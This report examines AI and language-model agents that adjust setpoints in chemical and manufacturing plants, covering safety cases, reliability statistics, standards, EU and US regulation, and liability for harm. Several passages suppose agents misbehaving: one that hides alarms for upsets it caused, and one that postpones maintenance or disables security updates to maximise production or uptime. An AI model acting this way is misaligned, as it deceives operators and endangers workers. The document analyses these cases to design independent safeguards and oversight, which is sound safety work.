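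accidents per year = 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001

The column would now burst once in 1,000 years on average, although every piece of equipment is as reliable as before. Even if the agent hides the alarm in only one in ten of the upsets it causes, the operator's probability of failure rises from 0.1 to 0.19 (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), and the accident rate almost doubles, to one in about 5,300 years.

The plant could restore the original figure with a safety system that fails only one time in a thousand, but this would probably need extra sensors and valves, and barring the agent from that one alarm costs far less.

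An agent that suppressed unimportant alarms could make the plant safer, provided that it had no control over the few alarms on which the analysis depends. The analysis assumes that the operator misses one alarm in ten, which is optimistic in conditions like those at Toledo. If a flood of alarms makes the operator miss half of the important ones, the column's accident rate rises to one in 2,000 years, even without any AI.

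The plant could formally claim little of that improvement. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows a risk reduction factor of up to 10 for an alarm with an operator's response. Above that, inspectors treat the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together as a safety instrumented system. Primatech adds that the guidelines in IEC 61511 call for a human reliability analysis before anyone claims a factor above 10 for an operator's action.

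Even a safeguard credited with reducing risk by only a factor of 10 needs evidence. A newer American standard, ISA-84.91.03, covers these safeguards. According to Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03*, plants should identify which ones they rely on, test them, control changes to them and record when someone bypasses them. An agent that hides an alarm has bypassed it, so the plant would need to record each instance.

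### What a clean record can prove

The analysis assumed that the agent causes an upset once in ten years, and the obvious evidence for that is a long run without one. Suppose dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

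The AI at Yokkaichi ran for 35 days in its first trial and has now been in use for more than four years. If neither period included a dangerous failure, the formula gives:

| Time without a dangerous failure | Upper bound per hour | The record cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 35 days (840 hours) | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | One failure every 12 days |
| Four years (35,000 hours) | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | One failure every 16 months |
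| 34 years (300,000 hours) | 10⁻⁵ | One failure every 11 years |

The 35-day record falls short of the threshold for SIL 1 by a factor of more than 350, and the four-year record by a factor of almost 9. The AI may be far better than these bounds, but neither record can show that.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated that someone who has seen a program run for a certain time without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only about an even chance of running as long again.

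Companies could combine their records if all their columns used the same software under similar conditions. Thirty-four columns running for one year would then provide as many hours as one column running for 34 years. A simulator could produce 300,000 hours in days, but those hours would test the agent against the simulator's assumptions. The record must also include every time an operator or an interlock corrected the agent.

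### When the agent is not a safety function

These numbers would rule out almost any new AI if the column's safety depended directly on it. A plant can avoid that by treating the agent as a possible cause of upsets and relying on other equipment to prevent the accident. The agent then needs no SIL and has a much easier reliability target to meet.

Suppose the case assumes that the agent causes one upset a year, ten times as many as before. The plant installs a safety system that fails one time in a thousand, and the operator still misses one alarm in ten. The accident rate is then 1 × 0.1 × 0.001 a year, or one accident in 10,000 years, as in the original case. Three years without an upset are enough to support the new assumption, because after n years without one, the upper bound on the rate is 3/n a year. Real plants can collect that much evidence, though they would have to operate under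 closer supervision for the first three years.

This approach also works only up to about one upset a year. According to Primatech, the second edition of IEC 61511 sets the boundary between low and high demand at one demand on the safety function a year. Above that rate, engineers normally judge the safety function by its dangerous failures per hour. An agent that tripped the column every month would be over the boundary and relying on the safety system for routine control.

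A safety case that relies on other equipment, rather than on the agent choosing well, must show that the limits hold against every sequence of permitted commands, including bad ones. For the column, engineers could assume that the agent sets 12 tonnes of steam just as the condenser loses its cooling. They then compare the safety system's response time with what IEC 61511 calls the process safety time, the time from the failure to the accident if the safety function does nothing. If that is 90 seconds, and the sensor, logic and valve together need 40, the claim holds with a margin of 50 seconds.

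The original hazard study may not cover the agent's behaviour. It was probably written with operators' habits in mind, such as keeping the steam well below the maximum on hot days. An agent that saves energy by running closer to the limits could leave less time to respond, even though each setpoint is permitted. Reviewers should repeat the study for the agent, including the kind of unfamiliar valve moves that worried operators at Yokkaichi.

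Some harms have no separate safeguard. The column's safety system reacts to pressure and would not detect an agent slowly sending impure product to the next unit, where it might react with something else. The case has to list such harms and, for each one, either add a safeguard or show that the agent can't cause it.

### The methods from York

The University of York has published two of the best-known methods for building safety cases for AI. AMLAS (2021), by Richard Hawkins and colleagues, covers machine-learning components. Its six stages deal with the component's role in the system and its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage supplies a template for part of the safety argument.

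Suppose the column's monitor uses a neural network to predict the pressure five minutes ahead. Under AMLAS, engineers would first work out what the network must do for the monitor, for example predict the pressure to within 0.1 bar near the alarm limit. They would then have to show that the training data cover hot days and a dirty condenser, that the people who verified the network used data its trainers had not seen, and that the network still works with the plant's real sensors.

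AMLAS is poorly suited to a general language model that a plant rents. It focuses on models that engineers train on labelled examples before use, but the plant has no access to the rented model's training data and did not choose its training goals. The plant can still write requirements and test the model against them, but it would have almost nothing to put in the parts of the argument about data and training.

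SACE (2022), by some of the same researchers, starts from the whole system. Its eight stages begin with the system's operating conditions and the decisions that could be dangerous in them, then cover a safe way of operating, requirements, design and possible failures, and end with verification. One stage deals with what happens when the system leaves its intended conditions. The column's case covers only normal running, so someone has to show how the agent would recognise a start-up or a change in the feed, and how control would return to the ordinary loops.

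SACE is the better starting point for a setpoint agent because most of the column's protection lies outside the model. York developed both methods for autonomous systems in general, including vehicles and robots, and published examples from process plants are hard to find.

### Standards for AI in safety systems

The international standards on AI and functional safety are still incomplete. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The column's agent is an example of the second case.

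TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I software under existing safety standards. They need additional methods for class II, which they can identify. Nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods for class III. A small neural network with a few well-defined inputs might qualify for class II. A large language model would probably fall into class III today, because its inputs and outputs are hard to specify.

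A technical specification with the same title, TS 22440, is to replace the report's general advice with more detailed requirements. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Under the plan published by BSI, the British standards body, the specification would keep the report's scope and apply to all types of AI, with most detail on machine learning.

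The revision of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on the third edition of its general part closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) had not published it by early December. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. A draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software if engineers also follow TS 22440. It provides no way to apply the standard to class III software. If the final text keeps this wording, a company could not use IEC 61508 to justify making a language model the column's safety system. This restriction would not apply to an agent outside the safety function.

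The new edition will also affect ordinary software. The software part of IEC (2026) adds requirements for regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change, and for the tools engineers use to develop software. A language model that writes PLC code for a safety function would presumably count as such a tool.

### Japan's guidelines for plants

Japan has guidelines specifically for process plants on evaluating the reliability of AI in plant safety. The industry ministry, METI, and the fire and workplace safety authorities published them in 2020 and revised them in 2021. The guidelines cover five uses: predicting how thin a pipe has become, inspecting pipes from images, diagnosing worn equipment, detecting early signs of trouble, and optimising operation, which is the closest to what a setpoint agent does.

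The guidelines divide quality into three levels, starting from the plant's needs. The first, quality in use, might mean saving steam in the column without causing more pressure alarms. External quality is what the AI's output must achieve to meet that need, such as a steam setpoint that keeps the pressure below a stated value. Internal quality concerns how engineers built the AI, for instance whether the data covered both summer and winter and whether small errors in the readings cause large changes in the output. The guidelines call for stricter evidence where a mistake could do more harm, taking into account other safety equipment that could correct it.

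This gives a plant a practical list of questions for suppliers, and it covers data in more depth than IEC 61511 does. It was written before companies began to test language-model agents in plants, so a user would have to adapt the questions about training data, as with AMLAS.

Yokogawa reports that Keiichiro Kobuchi, who proposed the Yokkaichi trial, and Masataka Masutani, who headed production engineering at the plant's owner, had both served on the committee that wrote the guidelines. The trial's safeguards therefore illustrate well what the committee intended, but the trial's success is not an independent test of the guidelines.

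### When an update reopens the case

A safety case covers one version of a system. If the column's agent receives a new language model, the upset-free years recorded with the old model no longer count, and n in the formula returns to zero, unless engineers can argue that the two models behave alike. At Yokkaichi, for example, the 35-day record may not apply to the version now in use.

Updating the model weakens some claims more than others. The steam valve closes as fast as before, and the agent's account can still write only to one setpoint, but the claim that the agent rarely causes upsets loses most of its support. A safety case that rests mainly on separate safeguards therefore takes much less work to keep up to date than one that rests on the model's good behaviour.

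Replaying recorded faults, as Vyas and colleagues recommend, can replace some of the lost evidence. The same statistics apply, except that n is now the number of faults instead of hours. If the new version handles 60 different faults correctly, it probably fails on no more than about 5% of faults like those. Showing 1% would take about 300. Repeating a fault adds less evidence than testing a new one. Alhazmi's best agent had no shutdowns in 39 simulated runs, but these were 13 scenarios run three times each. The upper bound on its shutdown rate would be 7% if all 39 runs were independent, but it is 21% if each scenario counts only once.

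Vyas and colleagues also consider a log essential for industrial use. It would record every proposal, the plant information the agent retrieved, the validation result and the outcome. After an update, engineers could compare the old and new versions' decisions in the same situations and examine those that differ.

Changes elsewhere in the plant can also undermine the safety case. IEC 61511 requires procedures to identify changes that affect the safety system, and Primatech's examples include redesigning ordinary control and changing staffing levels. Introducing the agent would often involve both. If a company then had one operator watch two columns, the assumption that the operator misses one alarm in ten would need new evidence, even if the software had not changed.

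### Do safety cases invite people to believe them?

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot-air pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who wrote and checked it had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because the type had flown successfully for over 30 years, and they had left many of the hazards they had identified open or unclassified.

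Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues more broadly in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because people whose task is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not. She would rather have analysts look for ways the system could cause harm. She also found little evidence that safety cases make systems safer than other approaches do.

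An agent's good record makes it easy to repeat the Nimrod mistake. The calculation above shows that four years of controlling the column without a problem proves little about rare accidents, even though such a record sounds convincing.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod one was badly done. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but make them shorter, have the people who run the equipment write them, and rename them "risk cases". These changes answer part of Leveson's criticism, but even well-meaning authors can be biased.

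Another reply is to make doubt part of the method. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed in 2013 that confidence in a claim should grow only as its authors eliminate specific reasons to doubt it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, likewise has authors record possible reasons for doubt, called "defeaters", and answer each one. For the column, a defeater might be that a technician turns off the high-pressure alarm for maintenance and forgets to turn it back on. The plant could answer it by having the DCS block the agent whenever that alarm is off.

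The people who write a safety case may still leave out doubts they find awkward, so someone else should look for them. According to IEC, the new edition of IEC 61508 will set requirements for how independent the people who check safety work must be. A plant could go further and pay an outside team to search on a simulator for any series of permitted setpoints that bursts the column. If the team finds one, the agent stays in open loop until engineers have changed the limits.

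## What do regulators and security agencies permit?

Even if a company's engineers accept the safety case for an agent, the company still has to check whether the law allows the agent to act. Neither EU machinery law nor the US rules on hazardous chemicals forbids an agent from changing a setpoint. Both regulate how companies build or alter equipment that could hurt people, and it takes some work to determine when those rules cover an agent. Security agencies have issued the strictest statements about AI in plants, but these are only advice.

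### Advice from nine agencies

Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025) for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Operational technology means the computers and equipment that control physical processes. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and a language model can invent plausible information that misleads operators.

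The agencies define safety as physical safety, but they do not list which decisions count as safety decisions. Closing the column's steam valve at high pressure clearly counts. Hiding the high-pressure alarm probably does too, because the operator's response depends on the alarm. Raising the steam flow from 10 to 10.2 tonnes, within limits that separate equipment enforces, is harder to classify. The agencies probably did not mean to include every control action, because they give separate advice on AI that controls equipment.

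CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to "limit" active control without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. They also want every process that uses AI to have a way back to conventional automation or manual control, and they prefer that plants push data out to the AI. If AI changes the control logic, they recommend points at which a person can step in, for example when a second sensor disagrees.

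The word "limit" can be interpreted broadly. Nobody approves each valve movement at Yokkaichi, which seems to go against the advice, but the plant's owner could argue that an AI has limited control if it operates only two valves within fixed limits.

Some of the advice is more practical. Plants should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. Their contracts should require suppliers to disclose any AI in a product, let the plant disable it, and warn the plant if they find that it can give bad advice. Operators should practise checking the AI against other evidence, such as a vibration reading or their own senses.

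None of this guidance is binding, so a company that lets a language model change setpoints does not break the law merely by ignoring the guidance. The company may still have to explain its choice after an accident.

### Later advice on agents

The agencies do not appear to have revised the plant guidance since. On 1 May 2026, ASD's ACSC (2026) and five partners, including CISA, published separate, stricter advice called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They write that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad access to critical systems.

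This guidance is mainly about language-model agents in ordinary IT, with examples such as purchasing and customer support. In a plant, it would rule out using agents for most recovery from faults. It might still allow an agent to adjust a setpoint if independent limits made a bad choice harmless.

One of their examples needs little change to apply to plants. An agent that has to maximise a computer system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. Similarly, an agent that has to maximise production could postpone a maintenance shutdown because it would stop production.

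The document, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, also recommends that a person approve any action where an error would have serious consequences, and that organisations put reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. An operator can reverse a setpoint change in seconds, but doing so will not restore a batch that the change has already spoiled.

Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency have since listed ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents in which an AI agent misbehaves. These practices are also voluntary, and they are not specific to industrial plants.

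### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is binding. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Its basic definition of machinery is a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system and a specific application. A bottling line fits this definition, but a distillation column is mostly a vessel and pipes, so the regulation covers its pumps more clearly than the column as a whole.

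Manufacturers of most machines may assess their own products and declare that they comply. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, assessment by a third party is compulsory for six categories. Two of them involve machine learning:

- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions
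- machinery with systems of this kind built in, but only as regards those systems

The third party, known as a notified body, examines a sample of the design, the manufacturer's whole quality system or each individual machine.

A safety function is one that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase it. A camera system that stops a press when a hand comes near has a safety function. Software that picks the press's speed to make more parts does not, so it needs no third-party assessment.

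The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving behaviour". The term could be read narrowly, to cover only software that keeps learning after delivery, or broadly, to cover any behaviour that comes from training. On the narrow reading, the camera would be exempt from this type of compulsory assessment if its manufacturer trained the model and then froze it before sale.

Other requirements apply to a machine's control system whether or not it needs a third-party assessment. Errors in its logic must not create hazards, and it must not prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command. The European Union adds three requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic that can operate with some autonomy:

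- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times.
- Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

Manufacturers must also reduce strain on operators, partly by avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which Mackworth's experiment showed people do poorly. A manufacturer would find this requirement hard to meet if its main protection against a bad agent was an operator watching it all day.

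### What changed in July 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the law for that product requires a third-party assessment. Machinery used to be on the list of products these duties would apply to directly.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a second list, where only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by adopting delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

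| Period | What covers a new machine with an AI safety component |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The 2006 Machinery Directive |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including third-party assessment of self-evolving safety components |
| From 2 August 2028 at the latest | The Machinery Regulation with added AI requirements, such as data quality, human oversight, monitoring after sale and incident reporting |

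Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may follow standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that their high-risk AI complies. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, stresses that the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements apply in full even without such standards (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026).

There will therefore be a period with fewer AI-specific duties for machinery, though other law will still apply. Machinery would have had to wait until 2 August 2028 even if it had not been moved, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in other products from August 2027 to that date. But those duties will start automatically, while the Commission still has to write the ones for machinery.

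### Double regulation or missing protection?

The argument for the change is that manufacturers should not have to satisfy two laws for one device. EUROGIP gives the example of a machine with a vision system that detects people. Both laws could have applied to it, but in principle the manufacturer now avoids a separate assessment under the AI Act.

The saving may be smaller than this suggests, because the AI Act already allowed manufacturers to include its requirements in the assessment for their type of product. They would still have had to follow two texts that define "safety component" differently. The AI Act includes a component whose failure endangers people, whatever its purpose, while the Machinery Regulation also requires the component to have a safety function and be sold separately.

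Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the AI Act as overregulation and calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real". For machinery, she will be largely right about the changes if the delegated acts reproduce the AI Act's requirements, as they are legally bound to do, because manufacturers would still have much the same work to do under a single text.

Workers' representatives worry that the requirements will be late or weaker. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, describe a forklift with AI emergency braking. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system does not recognise a person, and the brake does not engage. Neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.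 Ståhl and Romani argue that voluntary standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

The Machinery Regulation partly answers them. If the braking system in a forklift sold after 20 January 2027 counts as self-evolving, a notified body must assess it, and the system must be able to record its safety-related decisions. But the regulation requires this record only so that authorities can check compliance on request, and does not give the driver or the safety representative a right to see it. If the manufacturer froze the model before sale, these protections may depend on how authorities interpret "self-evolving".

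Ståhl and Romani also fear that lawmakers will narrow the definition of a safety component further, until it excludes systems such as AI-supported braking. The AI Act's current wording still covers a brake meant to prevent collisions.

### Management of change

For a chemical plant, older rules on managing changes matter more than machinery law. Since 1992 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has required companies with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals to manage changes through written procedures. The threshold for flammable gases and liquids is generally 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) in one process.

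Before a company changes the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures of such a process, it must consider five matters. For the agent that sets the column's steam flow, they might be:

1. **Technical basis:** Why should software set the steam, and what evidence is there that it can?
2. **Safety and health:** Does running closer to 12 tonnes on hot days leave less time to respond to an upset?
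3. **Operating procedures:** Who may switch the agent off, and how do they run the column afterwards?
4. **Duration:** Is this a three-month trial or a permanent change?
5. **Authorisation:** Who has to approve it?

The company must also inform and train the affected operators before the change takes effect.

The OSHA rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new steam valve that meets the same design specification as the old one. A new version of a language model would rarely qualify, because nobody can write a full specification of how the old one behaved. In a non-binding appendix, OSHA lists revisions to computer programs and changes to alarms and interlocks as examples of equipment changes.

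So if a cloud provider updates the model without notice, the column has changed without a review. Vyas and colleagues advise using a fixed version, which would help a company comply with this rule as well as test the agent. An agent that learns continuously is harder to accommodate because there is no obvious time to review it. The company could let it learn on a copy and review each new version before it reaches the plant.

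Companies do not normally treat an adjustment within a process's established limits as a change, because operators would then need a review every time they adjusted a setpoint. The same should hold for an agent that adjusts the steam between 8 and 12 tonnes, once the company has reviewed the agent and the range. If an agent had permission to rewrite alarm limits or interlocks, each rewrite would need its own review, and the agent would lose most of its advantage in speed.

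For AI that only gives advice, the security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly suggest putting its recommendations through the plant's existing change process.

In the EU, the Seveso III Directive requires the most hazardous sites to have procedures for planning modifications, so a European column full of flammable hydrocarbons could need a comparable review. Japan's guidelines on AI in plants are only advice and do not replace the country's safety laws.

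### An agent that only raises throughput

Suppose an agent sets the speed of a bottling line between 20,000 and 30,000 bottles an hour. The agent's only purpose is to fill more bottles. Separate equipment guards the moving parts and stops the line in an emergency.

Under the amended AI Act, software used solely for non-safety aspects of "performance optimisation" is not a safety component. But the European Union made an exception for AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the supplier's description of the product is not enough to exempt it. If a separate limiter holds the bottling line to 30,000 and the guards can contain broken glass at that speed, a mistake by the agent damages only bottles. If the agent can run the line too fast for the guards to contain broken glass, it is a safety component, even though nobody intended it to be one.

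Even the dangerous version would probably not be high-risk, because the second condition is that the law for the product requires a third-party assessment, and an ordinary bottling line is not in any of the six categories that require one. The future delegated acts cover only high-risk AI, so they would not apply to this agent. An AI that could injure someone may therefore be exempt from the AI-specific duties because it controls a type of machine that manufacturers may assess themselves.

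The Machinery Regulation's general requirements still apply if the manufacturer supplies the agent together with the line. The manufacturer must then make sure that errors in the agent's logic do not create hazards, but it may check this itself.

If the factory adds the agent later and this counts as a "substantial modification", the factory takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer for the modified line. Under the European Union's definition, the change can be digital or physical, but the manufacturer must not have planned for it, and it must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new protective equipment that involves altering the safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. An agent that stays within the original speed range would normally not meet these conditions. Raising the maximum to 36,000 bottles would meet them if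 the factory had to connect a new guard to the safety controls.

OSHA's rule on managing change would not normally apply to a bottling line unless the line was part of a process with a large quantity of a hazardous chemical, such as ammonia for refrigeration. A similar agent on an American column with enough flammable hydrocarbons for the rule to apply would need a review before it changed its first setpoint, even if its only purpose was to make more product.

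## Who answers when an agent's decision causes harm?

A company can comply with all of these rules and still have an accident. Anyone injured will need compensation, and investigators will want to know who was at fault. The injured person can often get compensation without anyone establishing fault, because some kinds of liability do not depend on it.

Suppose a food factory stores hot caustic cleaning liquid in a tank that has no separate high-level shut-off. The level sensor has been stuck at 60% since midnight, while the real level has risen to 70%. At 03:10 a language-model agent proposes raising the setpoint from 60% to 80% to have enough liquid for the morning's cleaning. The proposal appears on the operator's screen and takes effect after 20 seconds unless the operator rejects it. The operator is dealing with an alarm on another line and doesn't respond. The PLC still receives a reading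 of 60%, so it opens the inlet fully, and the real level rises by 2 percentage points a minute. At 03:25 the tank overflows and the liquid burns a worker on the floor below.

### What could each party have known?

The operator had the least information. During those 20 seconds the screen showed an ordinary level and a new setpoint within the permitted range. Operators in the simulator study that Reising and Montgomery described took about 49 seconds to deal with one alarm, so 20 seconds was probably too short even for an operator with no other work. The reading later stayed at 60% for 15 minutes with the inlet wide open, which was a better clue, but the operator was still busy with the other line.

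The employer knew much more, because its technicians had freed the same sensor twice that autumn. It could have replaced the sensor or fitted a second one with its own shut-off valve. It had also decided that one person could run several lines at night.

The integrator, the engineering firm that connected the agent to the plant, set the 20-second limit for a reply and the rule that silence counts as consent. The firm could have made the agent wait for an answer instead.

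The plant software vendor had written a validator that checked whether setpoints were within a range but not whether the readings were plausible. A level that stays exactly the same for three hours in a working tank is suspicious, and a few lines of ordinary code would have caught it.

The model's developer did not know about the tank. It knew that its model makes mistakes and could warn customers about them, but the proposal would have been sensible if the tank had really been 60% full. If the prompt included past readings, a more careful model might have detected that the reading had not changed.

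Most of the chances to prevent the injury therefore came in the months before 03:10, when people chose the equipment, the staffing and the 20 seconds.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for what it does. He starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do, so users can predict the result and answer for it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

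The usual way of dividing responsibility between manufacturer and operator fails for a learning machine, because neither can predict its behaviour. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she or he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. A system that learns by trial and error in use will make errors, and nobody can inspect a neural network to find out what it has failed to learn.

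Requiring an expert to approve each decision can defeat the purpose of using a machine. Matthias considers this requirement for a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and points out that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. The factory has the same problem, since it bought the agent because one operator cannot watch everything. The agent's language model may not learn while in use, but nobody can predict its answer to every prompt, so much of Matthias's argument still applies.

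The usual answer is that whoever chose to deploy the machine remains responsible for it. *Who's Liable When Industrial AI Agents Go Wrong?* (Kuntz, 2026) places responsibility on "the business" rather than the technology. Kuntz works for Augmentir, which sells AI agents to factories, and his answer leaves out the vendor, an omission that benefits Augmentir. But he is largely right about the factory. It could not have predicted the proposal at 03:10, but it could have predicted that an agent would eventually act on a bad reading, and it controlled whether that could burn someone. Similarly, an employer has to keep pedestrians out of a forklift's way even though it cannot predict which day the driver will misjudge a corner.

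Matthias partly anticipates this reply. He accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, but objects that there may have been no safer system to choose. A plant usually does have a safer option, such as a level switch and a shut-off valve, which need no AI.

The reply is weaker when everyone took reasonable care and nobody foresaw the harm. Perhaps no one deserves blame then, but the worker still has burns. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

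### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people usually blame someone, and the nearest person is an easy choice. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, and the operators wrongly inferred from an indirect one that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error. A presidential commission also described wider failings, but concluded that without human failures the accident would have been a minor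 incident. Elish points out that managers had tolerated a recurring blockage for weeks and told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The stall warning stopped when the nose was extremely high and came back whenever a pilot started to lower it, which was the correct move. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. News reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other aircraft.

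Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to these accidents but objects to treating those actions as the whole cause. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. Patients and their families sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the error, and investigators had already traced it to the software by the time the public heard of it.

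In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was off because Uber's system was driving. The safety driver may have been looking down. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

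The factory's operator could easily end up in the same position. On paper, the operator approved the change by not objecting, but they had neither the time nor the evidence to refuse it. After months of good proposals, automation bias makes an objection even less likely. Elish describes a similar arrangement in aviation, where an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. The 20-second window could protect the agent's suppliers from blame in the same way, while doing very little for the worker.

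### The employer's duty

Workplace safety law puts the main responsibility on the employer. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work requires employers to protect workers in every aspect related to the work, and the workers' own duties do not reduce that responsibility. It would therefore be a weak defence for the factory to argue that the operator said nothing.

The duty includes looking after equipment. HSE prosecuted ExxonMobil Chemical over pipes at its Fawley site in southern England. The company often inspected overhead pipes from the ground, sometimes with the insulation still on. Despite repeated leaks, it did not recognise that these inspections were inadequate until HSE took action. It pleaded guilty and was fined about £267,000. The case did not involve automation, but a factory that kept freeing a stuck sensor instead of replacing it would be open to the same criticism.

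A closer precedent is the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, in December 2005. A tank overflowed after both its level gauge and its independent cut-off switch failed, and more than 250,000 litres of petrol spilled out. A court later fined five companies a total of £5.35 million, according to SHP Online's *£5.3m fine for Buncefield devastation*. PWE's *£9.5m Buncefield fines* gives the amounts for four of them, which leaves about £3.6 million for Total:

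| Company | Role | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Total UK | Ran the site day to day | About £3.6 million |
| Hertfordshire Oil Storage | Responsible for the site overall | £1.45 million |
| British Pipeline Agency | Supply company | £300,000 |
| TAV Engineering | Designed the switch | £1,000 |
| Motherwell Control Systems | Installed and maintained equipment | £1,000 |

A jury convicted both suppliers of failing to protect workers and the public. Their fines were the two smallest, but English courts take a company's means into account, so the amounts do not show that the suppliers were nearly blameless. IMechE's *Guilty list at Buncefield trial grows longer* reports HSE's remark that TAV had visited the site only once. An AI vendor that never looks at how a plant uses its product should not assume that staying away will protect it from liability.

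All five defendants were companies, although the operators had missed a chance to catch the failure. The gauge's software could raise an alarm when a tank's level did not move as planned. According to a technical paper on the accident held by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, this function was not set up correctly for the tank and operators had not been using it properly. Buncefield therefore shows that investigators can look beyond the operators' mistakes, at least when they have years to do it.

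### A claim against the makers

The worker may also have a claim against the maker of a defective product. The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends such claims to software, including AI that runs in the cloud. The worker has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive reaches the five parties in different ways:

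- The operator is not a manufacturer and faces no claim under it.
- The employer counts as a manufacturer if it developed the agent for its own use.
- The integrator counts as one if it sold the agent under its own name or substantially modified it. If it only configured the vendor's software, it provided a service, which the directive does not cover.
- The vendor is the manufacturer of the agent.
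- The developer is the manufacturer of a component, the model. It can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the vendor's design. If it is based outside the EU, the worker can also claim against its importer or authorised representative.

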